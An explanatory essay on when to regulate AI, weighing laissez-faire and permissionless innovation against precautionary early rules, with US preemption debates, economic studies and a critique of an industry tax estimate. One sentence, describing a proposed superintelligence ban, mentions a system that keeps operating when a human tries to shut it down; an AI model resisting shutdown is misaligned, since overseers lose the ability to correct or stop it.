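# Early freedom or early rules for AI: the laissez-faire debate and the argument that delay makes later regulation harder

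## Background: when to regulate a new technology

In technology policy, laissez-faire means that a government makes no rules specific to a new technology during its early development and relies on markets, general law and self-regulation. The rival, more precautionary approach is to manage risks from the start, before anyone can prove how serious they are. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes two camps in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) that draw opposite lessons from the internet. Advocates of laissez-faire credit the rise of electronic commerce to American policies of the 1990s that shielded the internet from regulation. The more precautionary camp connects the light regulation of social media platforms over the last two decades with a mental health crisis and democratic backsliding.

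The main objection to laissez-faire is that delay makes later regulation harder. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody yet knows its effects, but hard to change by the time those effects are clear. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who set it out in 1980. If he was right, governments that choose deferral (postponing technology-specific risk rules until regulators know more) may get the evidence only when they can no longer do much with it.

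### What counts as cognitive technology

Cognitive technology is technology that does or alters mental work such as perceiving, reasoning and using language. The term is defined by function rather than hardware, so its boundaries are loose. The paper *Offloading cognition onto cognitive technology* uses it most broadly and includes language itself, since speakers use language to shift part of their thinking onto other people's brains. Neurotechnology is a more typical example. The UK National Commission for UNESCO's *The Ethics of Neurotechnology* defines it as tools that measure, analyse or influence the human nervous system. Some definitions also include drugs. One on the EA Forum, a discussion site, lists antidepressants alongside brain-computer interfaces, and NATO (2021) discusses nootropics, compounds that people take to sharpen their thinking, as a possible enhancement for soldiers.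 The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology for cognitive enhancement* points out that, by this standard, every coffee drinker already uses a cognitive technology.

The question of when to regulate also arises for neurotechnology. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, the Recommendation covers the whole life cycle from design to disposal but is not legally binding. The World Economic Forum (2026) interprets UNESCO as calling for governance that anticipates harm rather than regulation that reacts to it.

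AI nevertheless dominates the argument, mostly because it already reaches so many people and because legislators are writing laws for it now. American state legislatures had 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). AI also has far more political weight than brain implants. In one exit poll from the November 2026 congressional elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

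### Whether to make rules, when, and for what

Whether AI needs its own rules is a separate question from when to make them. One legislator may believe that AI will eventually need its own statute but want to wait five years. Another may believe that it never will, because fraud committed with a chatbot, for example, is already illegal. Their positions are easy to confuse because both vote against the bill under consideration. Evidence of harm would give the first legislator a reason to change their vote, but the second would have a reason only if existing law had failed to deal with the harm.

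In the United States, another dispute tends to overshadow both questions: whether federal law should displace state law, which is known as preemption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December 2026 panel in Washington. The panelists, a Republican lawmaker from Utah, the head of a technology trade group and a privacy advocate, all agreed that AI requires greater oversight but disagreed about how much of it the federal government should control. Opposition to a state AI law is therefore weak evidence of opposition to AI rules in general.

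Rules can also apply to different stages of a technology. When a company trains a large language model and offers it to the public as a chatbot, rules on development govern how the company trains and tests the model. Rules on deployment govern its release as a product, and rules on use govern what people do with it, such as when an employer has the chatbot rank job applicants. American legislators have fought over the line between development and use. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. As Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have left the states free to regulate the use of AI but barred them for three years from regulating how developers build it, which critics consider the most important part for safety.

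The chatbot example also illustrates the main regulatory tools. Ex ante regulation applies before harm occurs. The law might require the company to test the model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or obtain a licence before release. Ex post remedies apply afterwards. If the chatbot's medical advice seriously harms a user, the user may sue, or a regulator may fine the company or order it to withdraw the product. Self-regulation is what the company imposes on itself, such as its own tests or an industry standard it chooses to follow. General law, including contract, negligence, consumer protection and anti-discrimination law, applies to the chatbot as it would to any other product. Risk management, which means identifying, measuring and reducing possible harms, can take place under any of these, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

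Ex ante rules apply before harm occurs, while early rules are adopted when a technology is new, so a rule can be early without being ex ante. Two bills before Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking sue the operators and developers of AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress would be legislating while AI agents are new, but the courts would act only after a break-in.

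Liability affects firms' behaviour even before anyone is hurt, because firms plan around it. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, written for the Brookings Institution, the management scholars Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue that strong liability makes firms innovate too little, since they bear the losses from an experiment but capture only part of its social gains. With no liability, firms race to market and leave the dangers to others. They argue that restrictions, withdrawal and liability could all, in principle, steer firms towards the same socially desirable result, but which works best in practice depends on how much the regulator knows about a technology's risks and benefits at the time.

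### Four positions

More than a decade before today's chatbots, Sarewitz and Karas distinguished four perspectives on cognitive enhancement in *Policy Implications of Technologies for Cognitive Enhancement*, written after a workshop on the subject. Laissez-faire left the choice of enhancement to individuals. "Managed technological optimism" expected great benefits, but only if government took an active role. "Managed technological skepticism" looked to institutions more than to technologies for a good life, and the fourth perspective was a form of human essentialism. These perspectives differ in what people trust and value. The current dispute over AI is more about when to regulate and how binding the rules should be, and four positions cover most of it.

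Those at one end of the debate want no new rules for AI. Among governments, the Trump administration comes closest to this position. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on AI safety plans and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But the administration does accept some regulation, and the next month it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

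Even pure laissez-faire seldom means no law at all. A chatbot company is still liable for deceptive advertising, and an employer who turns away women on the chatbot's advice still breaks discrimination law. Some laissez-faire policies are themselves laws. Social media platforms' protection from liability was a legal privilege, and the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US Senate struck from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, would have been a federal law. Supporters and opponents of laissez-faire therefore disagree about whether general law, which legislators wrote with other products in mind, addresses the harms of AI early enough and deters the worst of them.

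A second group would wait for evidence of harm before regulating. This is close to permissionless innovation, the principle that the law should allow new products by default and restrict them only after somebody shows serious harm. Bryan and Teodoridis hold a moderate version: they generally prefer ex post liability and would reserve early restriction for harms that are "specific, foreseeable, and preventable". They cite the European Union's AI Act, whose first proposal, in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages but never mentioned large language models, regulators' main concern by 2024. This is good evidence that early drafters guess wrong, but weaker evidence that their mistakes last, because the EU added rules for general-purpose models before it adopted the act in 2024.

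The third position is to impose light duties early, chiefly in order to learn. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill, is a clear example. His bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only very large training runs reach, and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast lists what these large developers would have owed:

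- a public safety plan;
- a report of any safety incident to a state office within 15 days;
- a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach.

Employees who reported problems would have gained a right to sue. Nothing in that list stops a company from releasing a model. The best argument for the duties is that they produce the kind of evidence the second group is waiting for, since some harms stay hidden unless somebody has to report them. But the duties work only as well as the measurements behind them. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure, as Keith reported. The Utah bill passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate.

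The fourth position favors binding early limits, often based on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full proof does not justify delaying protection. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. One of its criteria for superintelligence is that a system can keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. In neurotechnology, Bublitz et al. (2025) propose a ban on implantable consumer devices for children and a moratorium on all non-medical implants, lasting at least until regulators have a mandatory test for adverse mental effects.

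Actual bills combine these positions. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, consists mostly of incident reports, audits and safety assessments, but it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A Senate draft from the same year goes further towards binding limits, with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, and it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

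### Four senses of "harder"

The case against delaying regulation rests on the claim that regulation gets harder with time. "Harder" can refer to at least four kinds of difficulty, which have different causes and don't necessarily arise together.

The technical kind of difficulty arises when nobody can easily alter or recall the system. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can change it overnight. If the company has instead published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, copies sit on machines it does not control, and ordering the company to retrieve them would not work. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, addresses only this difficulty. At the extreme, late action fails entirely. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* compares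 AI harms that spread quickly with a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it.

Economic difficulty means that changing the technology has become expensive. By the time a regulator wants the chatbot changed, hospitals may have built it into their records and schools into their teaching, so a change requires new software and retrained staff. Economists and historians of technology call a technology entrenched when other things have adjusted to it and changing it has become costly or slow. *Governing the AI–biotech convergence* describes the process as embedding in institutions, markets and social practices. The regulator can still order the change, but more people have to pay for it, including many who had no part in the original decision.

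Later regulation is politically harder if its opponents have grown stronger. The chatbot company now has revenue to spend on lobbying and users who would miss the product. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that firms with concentrated stakes have more reason to influence rules than consumers, whose interests are scattered. But a visible accident or an election can also strengthen supporters of regulation and make it politically easier.

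Rights, contracts or statutes can make a technology legally difficult to change. If the Great American AI Act had passed as drafted, a state might have found a flaw in how a company trained its chatbot and had no power to require a fix, even if engineers could make it in an afternoon at little cost. At the December panel, Fiefia said of a three-year freeze on state law, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Floor preemption, by contrast, leaves stricter state laws in force, and Trahan moved the FRONTIER Act in that direction in November 2026.

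People who want fewer rules also argue that delay makes later action harder. In May 2026, Andy Jung of TechFreedom warned that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", referring to a federal law that would replace the growing number of state ones (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Regulations can become entrenched just as products can, so a government that fears acting too late has to consider which will be harder to undo.

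## The case for leaving early development largely unregulated

The case for laissez-faire has five premises:

1. Regulators cannot know what people will do with a young technology or how it will harm them.
2. General law, such as the law of negligence and fraud, can deal with harms as they arise.
3. Early rules suppress benefits that nobody ever sees.
4. Rules favour established firms, which come to influence the regulator.
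5. A country that restrains its own developers loses ground to its rivals, above all China.

Advocates conclude that permissionless innovation should be the rule for new technology, but few rely equally on all five premises. A libertarian law professor may care mostly about general law and a Republican congressman mostly about China, so a good objection to one premise may not persuade an advocate who relies mainly on another.

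### Permissionless innovation

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised the term "permissionless innovation" in his 2014 book of that name. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which developers have to show that a product is safe before they release it. Under permissionless innovation, anyone who wants to stop a product has to show that it would do serious harm. The two approaches lead to much the same decision when the evidence is good, but to different decisions when it is poor, as it usually is for a new technology.

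In a post about AI on the blog Tech Liberation (2018), Thierer warned against making "worst-case thinking" the default and argued that precaution could deprive people of life-saving products. He still wanted some governance, but through soft law, meaning codes of conduct, best practices and negotiations among companies, officials and critics, none of which needs a statute. One of his examples was the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, which dates from the early 1970s and was revised in the early 1990s and in 2018. The example is a little awkward because two revisions in about 45 years is slow even compared with the pace of legislation.

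Thierer would also leave AI products to the agencies that already supervise their fields, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration for drones. He opposed creating a single agency for all AI. This arrangement suited the AI of 2018, when most systems did one job. A single model can now draft contracts, give medical advice and search software for weaknesses, and no existing agency is responsible for all of these uses.

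In the 2014 book, Thierer makes an exception to permissionless innovation for harms that are tangible and highly probable, and he lists immediacy, irreversibility and catastrophic scale among the features that would justify precaution. The worst outcomes that people fear from AI would be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody can show that they are highly probable or immediate. These fears might justify an early rule if two or three of the features are enough, but not if a harm must have all of them.

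### What regulators can know

The argument from ignorance goes back to Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued that a central economic planner cannot collect the "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" that good decisions need, because it is scattered among millions of people. With AI, for example, a nurse who finds that a chatbot explains discharge instructions well but muddles doses knows something that no agency does. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Hayek's point to AI legislation. He argues that legislators who act early have to guess the pace and direction of innovation, so they write answers into law before anyone has settled the questions.

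Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington, relies on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. A risk has known outcomes and odds that someone can calculate, as an insurer does for house fires. Under uncertainty, nobody can list all the outcomes or calculate their odds. In the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), she contrasts AI with medicine. The people at risk from a new drug are mainly those who take it, and trials show roughly which doses are unsafe. The developer of an open-source AI model can test it but does not control what other people build with it.

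Howell teaches decision-making under uncertainty, and her usual advice is "rather than rushing to regulate, wait to get a little bit more information". She adds that a premature safeguard can itself cause harm. She argues that when the law required a man with a flag to walk in front of early cars, pedestrians learned to watch the man and were unprepared for faster cars once he was gone.

But uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait, because harms that nobody can list in advance could be large. Howell's evidence for optimism was a Stanford report that counted 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often people used AI. This evidence is weak because the count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A low rate per use is also a poor measure of rare but severe harms. By October 2026, technology companies had spent the year disclosing their models'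 involvement in cyberattacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

Hayek's argument also applies better to how AI is used than to what it can do. Nobody has a full picture of how hospitals and schools use chatbots. But a handful of companies know most of what there is to know about whether their newest models can break into a computer network, and a regulator could obtain that knowledge by requiring tests. Howell replies that engineers are the wrong experts because they specialise so narrowly that they may not foresee how people will use their systems, and that the deepest uncertainty arises where different systems interact. She is convincing about uses, but less so about abilities that a company can measure before release. Hayek's argument is therefore strong against detailed early rules for particular uses, but fairly weak against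 requiring companies to test models and report the results.

Some advocates treat release as the best way to learn. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, argues that laboratories discover how to reduce AI's risks by experimenting, and that good experimentation tolerates errors that are "small and diverse". This condition is sensible but limits the argument. A flaw in a model that thousands of companies have built into their products is neither small nor diverse, because it reaches all their customers at once.

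### Whether existing law is enough

In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that its subject was not worth teaching. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, he pointed out that many court cases involve people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them. But a course on "the law of the horse" would teach students less than courses on contract and negligence, because the principles that decide these cases have little to do with horses. Easterbrook also doubted that lawyers understood the internet well enough to write good rules for it. He preferred clear property rights and rules that let people make their own bargains.

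Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the same case for AI. Existing law compensates people for injuries, enforces contracts and punishes crimes, and he argues that judges can extend it case by case to defamation by language models, deepfakes and manipulative design. He thinks new law should be "rare, modest, and general", partly because of what administrative lawyers call ossification. Revising a regulation takes so many procedural steps that agencies put it off, so a rule written for one generation of technology stays in force for the next.

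Lawsuits under general law, however, usually require someone who knows they have been harmed and can prove who did it. A job applicant may never learn that a model ranked her last. A million people who each lose two dollars have little reason to sue. And if a company could cause more damage than it could pay for, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. In a letter to Congress, the National Consumer Law Center defends state AI laws, arguing that they fill gaps in federal protection (NCLC, 2025).

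Voluntary commitments may not fill those gaps either. David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law". He pointed out that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. Courts take years to decide a case, so a precedent about one model may come after people have stopped using that model. This delay matters more for questions about what counts as reasonable testing than for broad principles, which carry over from model to model.

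Dickinson replies that critics compare real courts with an imaginary agency. Real agencies have biases, enforce selectively and depend on the industries they regulate for expertise. His case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against hacking. Prosecutors later used it against people who had merely broken a website's terms of service, and the Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021. The Act is a good example of how a technology-specific law can go wrong, but it is also a criminal statute with unusually vague wording. Prosecutors would have much less room to interpret a duty to publish test results so broadly.

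David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, wants product liability rather than an approval regime to discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under product liability, a company pays for the harm that its defective product causes. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the company was careless. Relying on liability can still require new legislation. The European Union's strict liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026, apply to software because legislators rewrote an older directive to include it.

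Companies can also face liability and safety rules together. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed federal safety rules that would leave companies liable for harm even when they had complied, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). General law can probably handle a large share of ordinary AI harms. The case for relying on it alone is weakest for harms that are hidden, widespread or too large to compensate.

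### Benefits that never appear

Advocates of laissez-faire argue that regulators systematically underestimate the harm their rules do because they hear only from people harmed by products that were released. Families can complain and sue when a drug kills a patient, but patients never learn that a drug nobody developed might have saved them. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, applies this argument to a bill from Senator Josh Hawley that would make developers submit their most advanced models to the Department of Energy before release. The article interprets the bill as allowing the department to nationalise a model it considers dangerous, and argues that fewer people would then try to build better models.

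Economists cannot observe the products a rule may have prevented, so they compare markets with and without the rule. Three careful studies do this, and each finds substantial losses from regulation, but none tests what happens when a government regulates a technology from the start.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 to study the effects of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. They estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them implies that, in the long run, the law reduces both app use and the value users get from apps by about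 a third. The loss is so large partly because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so when they launch fewer apps, some that would have been successful are never released.

The study had no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison, because the app store is global and the law reached any app with European users. If Google changed its own rules for the store in the same period, those changes could account for some of the effect. The study also leaves out the value of better privacy, and some of the missing apps may have misused personal data.

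Smartphone apps were about ten years old in 2018, so this was not an early rule. The two main results support different conclusions about timing. The fall in new apps supports Thierer, since an early rule could also have discouraged developers from trying. But many of the apps that disappeared came from developers who had not planned for the law. In 2008 there were far fewer apps for a privacy law to drive out, so part of the measured damage came from regulating late.

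*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees takes on new duties, including a works council and profit-sharing. This could give companies just below that size less reason to innovate, because a successful invention would push them over the threshold. The share of innovating firms does drop sharply just below 50 employees, and these firms respond less when demand for their products rises. Using a model fitted to the data, the paper estimates that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. However, the loss was confined to incremental improvements, and the firms that did innovate tended to attempt bigger breakthroughs.

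The study is useful as a warning about thresholds, but not as evidence about when to regulate a technology, because French labour law covers bakeries as well as software companies. Many AI bills apply only above a certain revenue or amount of computing power. The Utah bill, for example, sets its revenue threshold at $500 million a year. A developer just under such a threshold has the same reason to stay small as a French company with 49 employees.

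The closest evidence on approval before release comes from medical devices. The FDA usually requires clinical evidence and formal approval for Class III devices, the riskiest of its three classes, while makers of Class II devices usually only have to show that a product is similar to one already on sale. In the working paper *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers compared device types that the FDA had moved to a less strictly regulated class with similar types that it had not moved. After a move from Class III to Class II, patenting and applications for new devices rose by about 200% relative to the comparison group. New firms entered the market, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell.

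Rogers also found that serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably increase, and for some types of device they fell. Federal approval protects makers of Class III devices from many lawsuits, and he suggests that makers take more care under lighter approval because they are exposed to more litigation. His findings are good evidence for Sacks's view that liability can replace approval, at least where victims can identify the product that hurt them.

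But the FDA tends to relax the rules for a device after years of use have shown how it behaves, so these devices were not a random sample. Rogers's results therefore support starting with strict rules and loosening them as evidence comes in, which is almost the reverse of permissionless innovation. They also show that a regulator can keep strict rules for too long. If lighter approval tripled patenting without a measurable loss of safety, patients had probably been missing useful devices for years.

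Light regulation could also reduce innovation in the long run. James Pethokoukis, who interviewed Howell, said he had heard supporters of early rules argue that without them, something will go badly wrong and the public will demand a much harsher response. Howell replied that early rules prevent such a disaster only if the people writing them know what to regulate against. This is a fair objection to detailed rules, but it does not address the possibility that a severe accident would lead to worse rules than legislators would write in calmer conditions.

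### The trade group's $600 billion estimate

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which according to CFO Dive lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, has estimated in dollars the benefits that state AI laws might suppress. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), also by Wagener, put the benefit at up to $269 billion.

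| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Assumed increase in AI adoption from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on $1.3 trillion of federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | about $3.2 trillion |
| Share of output collected in federal tax | 17% | 17.3% |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
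| Total | up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

Most of the difference comes from how Wagener counted growth. In May he added the same $120 billion of output every year, while in November he let the gain grow each year until it reached $659 billion in 2035. For the smaller part of the estimate, cheaper federal contracts, he assumes that uniform rules would lead professional-services firms to adopt 20% more AI, but he gives no source for that figure.

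The larger part has a more serious problem. Wagener took a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035, and credited the entire gain to preemption. That would be right only if state laws wiped out all the growth AI would otherwise bring by then. Wagener does warn that conflicting state laws could slow adoption "to a crawl", and he expects most of AI's domestic benefits to arrive after 2035 without preemption. But some of the gain would still come sooner, and he does not estimate the length of the delay. If state laws reduced the gain by a tenth, preemption would add about $56 billion in tax revenue, not $561 billion.

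Official forecasters do not expect such an extreme effect from state laws. The Congressional Budget Office's 2026 forecast already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth until 2036, according to CNews' *Гарвард предупреждает* (2026), reporting on research from Harvard and the Brookings Institution. The office bases its forecasts on current law, so it expects a good part of AI's benefit to come without preemption.

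Wagener also assumed that the Treasury would tax AI's gains at the average rate. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* points out that taxes on labour bring in about two-thirds of federal revenue, so growth that comes from replacing workers could yield much less tax. According to Pinner (2026), in *AI Could Raise US Tax Take $216B By 2030, Report Says*, the Yale Budget Lab estimated that rapid adoption of AI could raise up to $216 billion in extra tax in 2030, and about twice as much if the gains did not go disproportionately to capital. Even the lower figure is more than four times Wagener's projection for that year. His view of AI's growth potential may therefore be too cautious, but that does not justify crediting all of the growth to preemption.

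Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce reports that applying requirements like those in Colorado's AI law nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. That is at most a fifth of the $272 billion in extra output that Wagener attributes to preemption in the same year. The two estimates cover different sets of laws, but both depend on assumptions about how much regulation slows adoption, which nobody has yet measured well.

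### Incumbents and capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One effect that advocates of laissez-faire usually have in mind is that compliance costs favor large companies, which can spread the expense of lawyers and paperwork over billions in revenue, whereas a start-up cannot. Howell fears that only very wealthy companies will be able to comply with the EU's rules. She also wonders whether European legislators see those companies as a de facto insurance fund, rich enough to pay for any damage.

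The other effect is that established companies can gain control over the regulator. Thierer used to have a magazine poster on his office wall showing America Online, Prodigy, CompuServe and Microsoft dominating online services in the 1990s. If a Federal Internet Commission had existed, he argues, these companies would have asked it for protection against newcomers. Companies that lead a young market often lose their position, but an early regulator might have kept these ones in place permanently.

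Sacks makes both complaints about AI. In August 2026 he called a plan for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences, and predicted "pure regulatory capture". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him. He has since objected to a safety bill, which he attributes to Anthropic, that would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Leading models use roughly a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks argues that the bill would impose costs on small developers that well-funded laboratories could easily absorb.

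Sacks has a point about the threshold, because as computing gets cheaper, a fixed one covers more companies that are nowhere near the frontier. But this is an argument for a higher threshold, or one that legislators update, and Sacks partly accepts that. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". A rule that applies only to the largest companies is unlikely to protect them from smaller competitors.

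Many large companies oppose AI rules, which is also a problem for the capture theory. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it, Broadband Breakfast reported. Defenders of the theory could reply that big companies would like no rules best, but would rather have one federal rule they helped write than fifty state rules they didn't. That may well be true. But if a company's support for a rule is evidence of capture and its opposition is evidence that the rule is a burden, almost anything the company does will seem to confirm the case against regulation.

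Stigler's evidence came from trucking and licensed occupations, where established interests were already well organised. If capture depends on organisation, waiting could make it worse by giving the industry time to grow and hire lobbyists. Thierer's example of online services suggests the opposite, since an early regulator might have protected companies that competitors soon overtook. The risk of capture is probably greatest when an agency decides who may enter a market, because established firms then gain most from influencing the agency. They have much less to gain when the rule only requires them to report accidents.

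### Competition with China

In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that AI companies could slow down if they wanted to but that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "then we will lose our edge to China" (NEPM, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Sacks had earlier put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) extends the argument to state laws, which it describes as a threat to national security.

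The argument works only if the rule would slow American developers substantially, China would not slow down as well, and a lead of several months significantly affects security. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, a reply to Thierer and Frazier on the New York State Senate's website, disputes that rules slow developers much. It argues that China regulates AI more heavily at the national level than the United States does and has caught up anyway. It also argues that compliance costs are trivial for trillion-dollar companies, and Thierer and Frazier do not estimate those costs.

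The comparison with China is less decisive than it looks because Chinese rules focus heavily on what AI services may tell the public, which makes them poor evidence of how limits on training would affect the pace of research. Some proposals would also delay companies as well as cost them money. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If Sacks is right about the size of the lead and China did not also wait, one such pause would use up between a fifth and a half of it.

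Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and he proposes extending the lead over them and using some of it to work on safety. InfoCom reports that he would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres, which he believes would give American companies time to develop their models more carefully. Supporters of permissionless innovation may find this hard to accept. In 2018 Thierer criticised a proposed expansion of export controls because it could hurt companies and open-source researchers.

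If the lead over China is as important as Johnson believes, he should worry about voluntary slowdowns too, because a month's delay helps China equally whether Congress orders it or a company chooses it. He could answer that companies would stop only for as long as they needed, while a moratorium might last longer than necessary. But a company that slows down alone also falls behind its American competitors, which gives it a reason not to slow down. Amodei argues that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

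Competition with China is a serious argument against a long moratorium that only the United States observes. It is a much weaker argument against minor duties such as incident reporting, which would hardly affect how fast a company can train a model.

### The position after the 2026 elections

According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress, and Hakeem Jeffries is set to replace Johnson as Speaker in January. Jeffries had called in September for "decisive congressional action immediately". Supporters of laissez-faire can no longer rely on unwilling leaders to keep Congress from acting on AI, although President Trump can still veto a bill.

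Sacks has responded mostly with warnings. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and argued that safety was up to developers (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Four days after the election he predicted that a federal department with power over model releases would use it to suppress opinions the government disliked. "The regulators give their notes on it," he said of a model awaiting approval (Freedom Bunker, *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet*, 2026). This is plausible for an agency that can reject a model for any reason, but less so for one that can only test whether the model helps people make weapons.

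The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has been more willing to discuss what a law should contain. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees a Democratic Congress and a Republican veto as an opportunity for light regulation. He favours a narrow law with a clear threshold for catastrophic risk, review by the courts and limits on executive power. Court review and limits on executive power would address much of Sacks's fear of censorship. The threshold resembles Thierer's exception for serious harm, but it would have to apply before a catastrophe happened, so somebody would need to measure what models can do in advance. A government that relied entirely on companies for those measurements could not independently tell when a model had crossed the threshold.

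## The case for managing risk before harm is proven

Entrenchment is only one reason to regulate a technology early. Even if a government could change AI as easily after twenty years as after one, people would bear the risk in the meantime, and some harms are too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. Suppose a company sells access to a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails, and a customer uses it to empty a pensioner's bank account. The subscription price does not include her loss, so the company has less reason to block such uses than it would if it bore the loss itself.

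The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose argument Bryan and Teodoridis summarise, expects externalities to distort AI in at least two ways. Firms will automate too many jobs because they ignore the social benefit of wages, and they will neglect risks to safety and democracy because those risks barely affect their profits. The claim about wages is more contested, since lower prices may give customers much of what displaced workers lose, whereas no similar gain offsets the harm when criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers.

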